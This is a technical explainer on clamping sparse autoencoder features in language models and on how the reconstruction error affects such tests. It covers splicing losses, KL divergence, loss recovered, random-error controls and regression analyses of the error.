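# Clamping sparse autoencoder features and handling the reconstruction error

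## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and feature clamping

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal state of a larger model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned parts, called features. Many features match something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of a particular bridge. Clamping a feature means overwriting its strength with a chosen number, often zero or something very high, while the larger model runs. Researchers do this to test whether the model relies on the feature, meaning that its ordinary computation uses the feature and removing it changes the output. However, the rebuilt state never quite equals the original, and this difference, called the reconstruction error, complicates the test.

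### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers that later layers use and update, where $d$ depends on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses two small open models, Pythia-70M ($d = 512$) and Pythia-410M ($d = 1{,}024$). Its activations come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score (a logit) for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

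Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A neuron here is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is one entry in the layer's activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) classifies most neurons in modern language models as polysemantic, but allows that a network may have dedicated neurons for its most important or most frequent concepts.

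The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little interference between them. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because the interference between many would cancel the benefit. A single neuron then responds a little to every concept whose direction overlaps with its own, so its behaviour looks jumbled.

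### How an SAE splits an activation

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. The general problem, dictionary learning, goes back to models of the visual system in the 1990s, and the SAE is a cheap approximate way of solving it. It has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

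Here $W_{enc}$ is a learned matrix, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned constant vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $x$, and on any given token nearly all its entries are zero. The decoder goes the other way. Each feature $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, a vector as long as $x$, and the reconstruction is the decoder bias plus the active directions, each multiplied by its feature activation:

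$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Whatever is left over is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so that

$$x = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

This last equation holds for every SAE because $e$ is defined to make it hold. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the same definition. The error is a full vector that differs on every token, and it is neither labeled nor broken down into parts.

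Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss as small as possible on average over a large store of activations (8 billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues). In the standard version, with every $d_i$ held at length one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes the total feature activation with strength $\lambda$. Without it, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features, making the result hard to interpret. The formula has no term for the model's output, so training the SAE makes the error small in length but doesn't guarantee that later layers make little use of what the error contains.

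The penalty also keeps the error above zero, even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Suppose an activation, after subtracting the bias, is exactly 10 units along one decoder direction, and $\lambda = 2$. Setting $z = 10$ reconstructs it perfectly and gives a loss of $0 + 20 = 20$. Setting $z = 9$ leaves an error of length 1 but gives a loss of $1 + 18 = 19$, which is the minimum. The same happens with many features. Scaling all the feature activations down by a small fraction reduces the penalty in proportion to that fraction, while the squared error grows only with the fraction's square, so a perfect fit is never optimal. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call this undershoot shrinkage and think it significantly harms SAE performance.

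Other designs avoid shrinkage but still leave some reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. But a sum of 32 directions from a fixed dictionary can reach only a small part of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and real activations also fall outside that part. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the activation dimension $d$, but the description is then no longer sparse. Any SAE sparse enough to be interpretable will therefore have some error.

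### Four measures

Two of the usual measures describe the SAE by itself. $L_0$ is the average number of active features, or non-zero entries of $z$, per token. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 features, $L_0$ is 50. Variance explained is the share of the activations' spread around their mean that the reconstruction captures. If it is 65%, the average squared length of the error is 35% of the activations' average squared distance from their mean.

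Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model of early 2024. They had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, though about 65% of the features in the largest did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million live ones. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Variance is measured in squared lengths, so at 65% the error vector is typically more than half as long as the activation's difference from the mean (the square root of 0.35 is 0.59).

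Researchers use cross-entropy loss and KL divergence to evaluate the model's predictions, which neither of the previous two numbers measures. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave 0.25, the loss is 1.39, so a lower loss is better.

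Bricken and colleagues apply this arithmetic to a small example with four equally common situations, each followed by its own token, and one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to both the first and second situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. On this argument, training can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network without superposition.

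Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of predictions with each other and ignores which token really came next. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the altered model gives it $Q(t)$, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' output distributions is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. For example, suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an edit changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the right one, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 both before and after the edit, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence is therefore often more sensitive than cross-entropy loss to whether an intervention changed what the model does. However, swapping the two distributions generally changes its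 value, and papers do not all use the same order.

### Zeroing a feature and turning it up

Researchers were editing models' internal states to test causal hypotheses before SAEs existed. Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023 and Bricken and colleagues in October 2023 extended the practice to SAE features in language models, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to a production model in May 2024. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing.

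In the first kind of test, the researcher clamps the feature to zero on text where it is normally active. This is a form of ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, the main effect was a lower logit for a following "s", as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". Bricken and colleagues did the same with a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. In one short Arabic context, zeroing the feature made the model worse at predicting every Arabic-script token and slightly better at predicting the full stop.

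Templeton and colleagues tested a more demanding case in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then zeroed each active feature in turn and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features that mattered most were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This contrast is better evidence than either result alone, because a feature whose removal merely disrupted the model would have mattered for both sentences. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

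The second kind of test turns the feature up. Bricken and colleagues held the Arabic script feature at its highest observed value while their model continued a list of the numbers from one to ten, to see whether the continuation would switch to Arabic script. The most famous example uses a feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures. With that feature clamped at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

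Zeroing a feature and turning it up test different things. A feature that was active on the text before the researcher zeroed it may have been contributing to the model's output there. Researchers usually turn up a feature on text where it was inactive, as in the ten dollars example, so the result shows what the direction can do to the output but is much weaker evidence about what the model was doing before the intervention.

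### Why the output change is hard to read

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two difficulties with concluding that a model relied on a feature because zeroing that feature made the model's predictions worse.

The first arises before anyone touches a feature. The simplest way to run the test is to compute the reconstruction, change one feature activation in it from $z_i$ to the chosen value $c$, and feed the result to the next layer in place of the original activation. Running the model on a reconstruction like this is called splicing. In terms of the original $x$, the next layer receives

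$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i - e$$

The middle term is the intended edit. The last term is the whole reconstruction error, which the splice has deleted. Even when $c = z_i$, so that the researcher has edited nothing, the model runs on $x - e$ and performs worse. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found that splicing alone raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) from 25 to 40. The error is also unlikely to be small compared with the edit. In dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single feature is one of perhaps 300 that together account for 65% of the variance, while the error alone may account for up to 35%. Comparing the edited run with the untouched model therefore mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of losing $e$, which may well be larger.

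A researcher can avoid this by leaving $e$ in place, as Templeton and colleagues did in their steering experiments. The second difficulty remains, because the edit itself can produce an off-distribution activation, one that the model never produces on ordinary inputs. The Golden Gate clamp sets the feature higher than any text in the SAE's training data did. It also creates an unusual combination of features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongly active features include the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The clamp raises only the first of these and leaves the others unchanged, probably at zero in a question about ten dollars. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is why they usually had to push features beyond their observed range to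 get interesting results. When they pushed much too far, the model repeated one token indefinitely.

Zeroing a feature can also produce unusual activations, even though zero is the most common value of almost any feature. If the Golden Gate feature is zeroed in a sentence about the bridge, the features that usually occur with it stay active, a combination that ordinary text may rarely or never produce. The later layers were trained on activations from ordinary text, and training did not determine how they respond to others. If the prediction changes, it may have depended on the feature, or the later layers may have responded badly to a vector unlike any they received in training.

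## Measuring the damage done by the reconstruction alone

A test of a feature begins with a reconstruction-only baseline. The researcher runs the model on the test prompts with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in and no features edited, and records the output. The difference between this output and the original model's output is the damage the SAE does by itself. If the researcher then edits a feature inside the reconstruction, the effect of the edit is the change from the baseline output.

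The damage can exceed the effect under study. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of GPT-2 small. Splicing an SAE into the model raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.081. Zeroing one of the fifty most important features in the spliced model raised it by a further 0.013 on average. This average excludes features that help reconstruct a single dominant direction; the importance of those features varies between training runs. Someone who compared the zeroed run with the original model would find a rise of about 0.094 and credit the feature with roughly seven times its real effect.

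### Rise in loss and KL divergence

The simplest measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the spliced model's loss minus the original's. If the loss uses natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and a rise of $\Delta$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$. A rise of 0.08 nats increases perplexity by 8%, and 0.24 nats increases it by 27%. The increase in Pythia-70M's perplexity from 25 to 40, described above, corresponds to a rise of 0.47 nats.

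KL divergence from the original output is the main alternative, and the two are more closely related than they look. Suppose that the next token in the text really followed the original model's probabilities $P$. Then the expected rise in loss from switching to the spliced model's probabilities $Q$ would be

$$\sum_t P(t)\big[-\ln Q(t) + \ln P(t)\big] = D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

For a well-calibrated model and a large sample of ordinary text, the average increase in cross-entropy loss should be close to the average KL divergence, although the two differ on individual tokens. Splicing in the reconstruction sometimes raises the probability of the correct token by luck, and when the change in loss is averaged, these gains cancel drops on other tokens. KL divergence is never negative, so nothing cancels in its average. A feature test often uses a few dozen prompts of one type, and averaging the change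 in loss over so few can hide a lot of the damage.

One argument for still using the loss comes from the discussion under Gurnee's *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (2024). A commenter argued that if the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, the SAE has probably missed something interesting, whereas shifts among wrong tokens are harder to judge. The commenter acknowledged that one may also want to explain cases where the model is confidently wrong. Both measures come from the same pair of runs, so it makes sense to report both.

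Neither has an obvious scale. Is 0.1 nats a lot? The remaining measures are attempts to answer that, with mixed success.

### Loss recovered

Many papers convert the rise into a percentage by comparing it with the effect of destroying the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{zero} - CE_{spliced}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

Here $CE_{zero}$ is the loss when the researcher replaces the whole activation at the same place with zeros. A score of 1 means the spliced model predicts as well as the original, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse than zeros.

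If the original loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss is 3 and the zero-ablated loss is 13, the score is $(13-3)/(13-2) = 10/11$, or about 91%, even though the typical (geometric mean) probability on the right token has dropped from 13.5% to 5.0%. This one-nat increase in loss is almost exactly the gap Delisle and Tan measured on Wikipedia text between Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-160M, which has about a fortieth of the parameters.

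The denominator is the problem, because zeroing the residual stream removes even the information about which token the model is reading and leaves the later layers almost nothing to predict from. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so a zero-ablated loss in the low teens is worse than uniform guessing. Almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues reject the score for this reason, though they report in a footnote that their largest GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on it.

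The score is also misleading for comparing different places in the model. An attention layer only adds its output to the running total, so zeroing that output may do little harm. Suppose zeroing it raises the loss from 2 to 2.05, and splicing in a reconstruction raises the loss from 2 to 2.01. Loss recovered is then 80%, lower than the 91% in the earlier example, even though the reconstruction does a hundred times less damage.

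*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still evaluates its SAEs by loss recovered against zero ablation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports both this measure and the rise in loss, which is better practice. Readers can calculate the rise from the percentage by multiplying $1 - \text{loss recovered}$ by $CE_{zero} - CE_{original}$, if the paper gives those two losses.

### Training compute and benchmark accuracy

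Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the damage by how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so one can match the spliced model's loss to an amount of compute. They did this for the autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of the loss, which has 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Splicing it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

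The two figures are compatible because late reductions in loss take a lot of compute. If each doubling of compute lowered the loss by 0.05 nats (a made-up rate), a tenfold cut in compute, or about 3.3 halvings, would raise the loss by only 0.17 nats, which is 1.7% of a zero-ablation gap of 10 nats.

Few people outside the large laboratories have a scaling curve for the model they study, but a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data is a rough substitute. In Delisle and Tan's figures, splicing one SAE into one layer of Pythia-6.9B raises its loss from 2.967 to 3.205, while Pythia-1.4B without an SAE has a loss of 3.190 on the same text. The spliced model is therefore slightly worse than a model with a fifth of its parameters and about a fifth of its training compute. These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so a better SAE would probably raise the loss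 less.

It is less clear what this implies for a feature test. To explain one narrow behaviour, the spliced model seems to need only to show that behaviour on the relevant prompts, not to be competitive on all text. But almost any decomposition reconstructs well on a narrow enough set of prompts. In the extreme case, a dictionary containing only a single activation vector reconstructs that activation perfectly and explains nothing. A sensible researcher would measure the damage on both the test prompts and general text, and be suspicious if the damage on general text is severe.

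Benchmark accuracy is a direct measure of how much the reconstruction alone harms the model. The 2024 post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply a particular missing word. The original model got 26.6% right. Replacing activations with their reconstructions did little harm in the early layers but lowered accuracy appreciably in the late layers. Replacing them at layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower for layer 11, so the loss would not have predicted which replacement hurt accuracy more.

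Accuracy is a coarse measure, though. On some passages the spliced model answered correctly where the original had not, even though the right word had become less probable, because the competing words had lost even more probability. These chance gains offset real losses in the total. With 1,000 questions and a score near 27%, the standard error is also about 1.4 percentage points, so a small drop is hard to detect without comparing the two models question by question.

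The same post shows that a published figure may not hold for longer prompts. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on passages of 128 tokens. The increase in loss was moderate up to that length but much larger beyond it, most of all in the early layers. A researcher using 500-token prompts would have done far more damage than the SAEs' published scores implied.

### Splicing losses for current dictionaries

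Most people now use dictionaries that someone else has trained. The largest recent releases include Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models, and two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use the rise in loss as a main measure of fidelity. They compute it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding the special start, end and padding tokens, and report the losses as curves rather than in a table. The rise is consistently larger for residual-stream SAEs than for those on attention or MLP outputs, even though the unexplained variance is about the same at all three sites. The rise shrinks as the dictionary gets wider or more features are active.

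He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, find the reverse ordering in Qwen3-1.7B, with attention SAEs recovering the model's performance worse than the other two. The conflict may not reflect a real difference between the models. McDougall and colleagues take the attention output before its final linear transformation, while He, Wang and colleagues take it after. They also give no formula for their measure, which they describe as the extent to which the model recovers its original performance. If that means a normalized score, the small denominator at attention layers would produce this sort of reversal.

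In the Qwen model's residual stream, recovery is good in layers 0 and 1, markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually improves after that. In GPT-2 small, recovery on short passages was worse in later layers. There seems to be no general rule about which layers recover well. He and colleagues also found that allowing more active features hardly changed the variance explained but improved the recovered performance, so the two measures can respond differently to the same design choice.

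Delisle and Tan do report their losses, for SAEs they trained in the same way on nine open models. The table gives the results for the middle layer of each model.

| Model | Loss before splicing | Rise on splicing | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.96 | 0.081 | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 98.0% | 88.7% |
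| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 99.0% | 85.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 93.3% | 78.3% |

Language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations stretch the spread of the data along one direction, which statisticians call the first principal component. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the total variance, the unexplained share splits into two parts:

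$$U_{total} = w_1 U_{dominant} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{rest}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction accounts for $w_1 = 99.888\%$ of the variance. The SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly but misses 33% of the remaining 0.112%. The total unexplained share is $0.00112 \times 0.33 = 0.00037$, so the researcher reports 99.96% of the variance as explained.

Variance explained is a poor guide to damage across models. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained in the table and the smallest rise in loss, while Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest variance explained and a rise in loss almost 50% larger. Removing the dominant direction makes the figure a more accurate measure of the error, but it still doesn't rank the models by damage, since Pythia-70M then has the highest variance explained and the second-largest rise in loss. The relation is much more regular within one family of SAEs, where Gao and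 colleagues found that the rise in loss follows a clean power law in the squared error when only the dictionary size changes.

The dominant direction affects some public releases more than others. Delisle and Tan find that the unexplained share outside it is typically 2.1 times the total unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the normalized form of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For the SAEs that the Qwen Team (2026) released in *Qwen-Scope*, the ratio is about 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 when the extreme tokens are excluded. The Qwen Team filtered activations with very large norms out of the training data, most of them from first tokens in two of the models. An SAE from this release that is spliced in at every position therefore has to reconstruct kinds of vectors it never received in training, so anyone who does this should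 check what happens if the first token keeps its original activation.

Even a very low splicing loss would be weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs on models with random weights often reach reconstruction scores similar to those on trained models. The splicing loss measures how much the test disturbs the model, and a researcher needs other evidence that a feature's label is correct.

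### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

None of these measures distinguishes between two possible causes of the damage. The error vector may do harm only because of its length, in which case any change of the same length would do as much harm. Or it may point in directions that affect the later layers unusually strongly. Wes Gurnee tried to separate the two causes in March 2024.

He used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. He tested them on about 2 million tokens of text, in 16,000 sequences of 128. As a control, he drew a random vector for each activation $x$, at the same distance from $x$ as the reconstruction but in a uniformly random direction. He then ran the model once with one layer's activations replaced by their reconstructions and once with them replaced by the random vectors,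 and computed the KL divergence from the original output each time.

The reconstruction gave 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random vector, depending on the layer, so length alone doesn't determine the damage. The rise in loss showed a similar gap. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards, so the difference wasn't due to a few extreme tokens.

Gurnee tested whether shrinkage caused the damage. When he shortened each original activation to the length of its reconstruction but kept its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the original length made the results slightly worse. The damage therefore came from the direction of the change. Random vectors with the same cosine similarity to $x$ as the reconstruction gave about the same low KL as random vectors at the same distance from $x$.

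Another possibility was that errors compound across tokens. He had replaced every position in the text at once, and an SAE may make similar errors at neighbouring positions, whereas the random vectors were independent. If a later layer sums 100 errors of equal length, the total is 100 times that length when they all point the same way, but about 10 times when they point in independent random directions.

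To test this, he replaced the activation at a single position, token 32, and measured the KL divergence there and over the following tokens in 16,000 contexts. All the effects became smaller, as expected, but the reconstruction still gave more than twice the KL of the random vector at token 32 and, except for layer 11, at the next token. Compounding therefore can't be the main explanation for the difference.

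The damage varied widely around the average. For individual tokens at position 48, he compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from 500 random vectors per token. Some reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, and others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction and random damage at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

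For SAEs on GPT-2's attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and in some layers more of it came from the change in length. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect because an attention SAE replaces only one layer's contribution to the residual stream. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, that lowering the reconstruction error might not make them more faithful to the model, and that future work should report the KL gap as a standard measure.

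### A control that follows the natural spread of activations

Gurnee listed a weakness in his own control, which uses evenly spread (isotropic) noise even though real activations are not evenly spread. Such noise is too easy a control because much of it falls in directions that later layers mostly ignore. Suppose a model's activations have 1,000 dimensions but in practice vary in only 500 of them, and later layers mostly ignore the rest. About half of a random vector's squared length would lie in the ignored dimensions. The SAE was trained on real activations, so its error probably lies mostly in the other 500. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so the SAE error would do about twice as much damage as the random vector even if nothing else about it were unusual. By this rough calculation, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 require only that the later layers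 use between 45% and 22% of the dimensions.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried pushing each activation towards a random target drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this control is too harsh. The push is the target minus the original activation, so it partly erases the original and changes the output more than a push that doesn't subtract it.

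Their replacement draws two random vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the right mean and covariance, takes the difference $x_1 - x_2$, scales it to the wanted length and adds it to the original activation. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. If activations are sums of feature directions, with $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$, then

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big]\, d_i$$

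The constant term cancels, leaving a random mixture of directions that the model uses. Some features enter with a negative sign, which has no clear meaning, so the control is imperfect. The two versions gave nearly the same results.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison on GPT-2 small, again with about 2 million tokens. They confirmed his result against isotropic noise, but the KL divergence of the SAE reconstruction was generally much closer to that of either new control. At layer 6, the two divergences were nearly equal for SAEs with quite different numbers of active features. They conclude that the errors are no longer pathologically large.

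This undercuts most of Gurnee's explanation but not his measurement. The reconstruction still changes the output several times more than isotropic noise of the same length, so the error is not harmless. It behaves more like a random mixture of other content added to the activation, although Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector linearly from the activation itself. At least at layer 6, the result removes the evidence that SAE training steers errors into especially damaging directions. At other layers the match is looser, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Their results are also averages for one small model, and they note that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

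The direction of the error still matters a lot for SAEs with other training objectives. Some researchers train SAEs to keep the model's output close to the original, either in addition to rebuilding the activation or instead of it. Lee and Heimersheim found that these SAEs can have long errors but a low KL divergence, which makes the length of the error nearly useless as a measure of damage. When they stretched such an error beyond its natural length, the output changed little at first and then changed sharply from a length of about 50 (the average distance between two real activations at that layer is 82). The errors of ordinary SAEs, by contrast, tracked the new control closely.

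Anyone building the new control for another model has to decide which tokens to use to estimate the covariance. Noise matched to that covariance has the same share of its variance along each principal direction as the data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan find that the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance when the first token of each text is included and 3% when it is not. With first tokens included, the noise would lie almost entirely along one direction that the SAE reconstructs nearly perfectly, so the comparison would be of very little use for measuring the SAE's actual errors. Leaving out the first token isn't enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction still holds 99.7% of the variance.

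## What the reconstruction error contains and how far it can be reduced

The reconstruction error is deterministic, because the same activation always gives the same reconstruction. Evidence suggests that at least a large part of it is also not noise in the looser sense of having no simple relation to the activation and carrying nothing that the model uses.

### Predicting the error from the activation

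Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation with linear regression. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. Because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, they dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each passage, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000.

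The first regression fits a matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ is as close as possible to the error vector $e$. If the model uses a unit-length direction $u$ that the dictionary lacks entirely, the error contains $(u \cdot x)\,u$, the part of the activation along $u$. This part is linear in $x$, so the regression can fit it. If the dictionary instead has the right direction, but the encoder outputs zero whenever the feature's true strength is below 3 and the correct value otherwise, the error along that direction is not linear in the true strength, because it grows with the strength up to 3 and then drops to zero.

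The regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features.

The second regression predicts the squared length of the error. It did much better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance, with the worst results in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, were much less accurate except in the first few layers, so the regression's accuracy doesn't come only from some words being difficult.

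If the reconstruction error is made of missing features with fairly steady strengths, a linear function of the activation can predict its squared length. Suppose the dictionary lacks two perpendicular features, one that always has strength 3 when present and another that always has strength 4. The squared length of the error is 9 when only the first is present, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are. The dot product of the activation with $a = 3y_1 + 4y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are unit vectors in the two features' directions, takes the same values, provided that the other features are perpendicular to these two. However, a predictable length doesn't show that the error is made of such features. If SAEs reconstruct computer code badly and the activation has a direction for computer code, a regression could predict long errors on code even if the error contained no such features.

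$B$ does more than correct uniform shrinkage, although the Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If every reconstruction were only 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation and perfectly predictable. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. This result is weaker evidence against shrinkage that affects some features more than others, since that also changes the direction of the reconstruction.

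### The linear and nonlinear parts

The regression splits the error in two:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear part}}$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed number of active features shrank the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear part about the same size. This suggests that a wider dictionary learns directions that were previously in the linear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat.

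Engels and colleagues took an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences favour the idea that the linear part holds more unlearned features, but neither is large.

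To measure how much each part matters to the model, they also spliced in the reconstruction plus one part of the error and recorded how much of the lost cross-entropy performance came back. Each part recovered performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have done slightly better than expected. A researcher therefore can't discard only the nonlinear part as noise and expect the model to behave normally.

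Larger SAEs also tend to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs of different widths at layer 20, multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's squared error well, though less well when the widths were far apart. If a feature test depends on a token with an unusually large error, that token will probably still be among the worst reconstructed in a wider SAE, so it helps to check the error on the test's exact tokens before choosing prompts.

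### What may be in the error, and how it affects a test

Engels and colleagues propose a model of where the error comes from. Suppose the activation is a sum of true features, with strengths $w_i$ and directions $y_i$, plus some dense remainder that no sparse sum can capture. If the SAE has learned the first $m$ features imperfectly and none of the others, then, leaving out the bias,

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} (w_i y_i - z_i d_i)}_{\text{mistakes on learned features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense remainder}}$$

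Shrinkage belongs in the middle term, as the case where $d_i$ is right but $z_i$ is too small. It should be treated separately from other mistakes because its effect on a test is more predictable.

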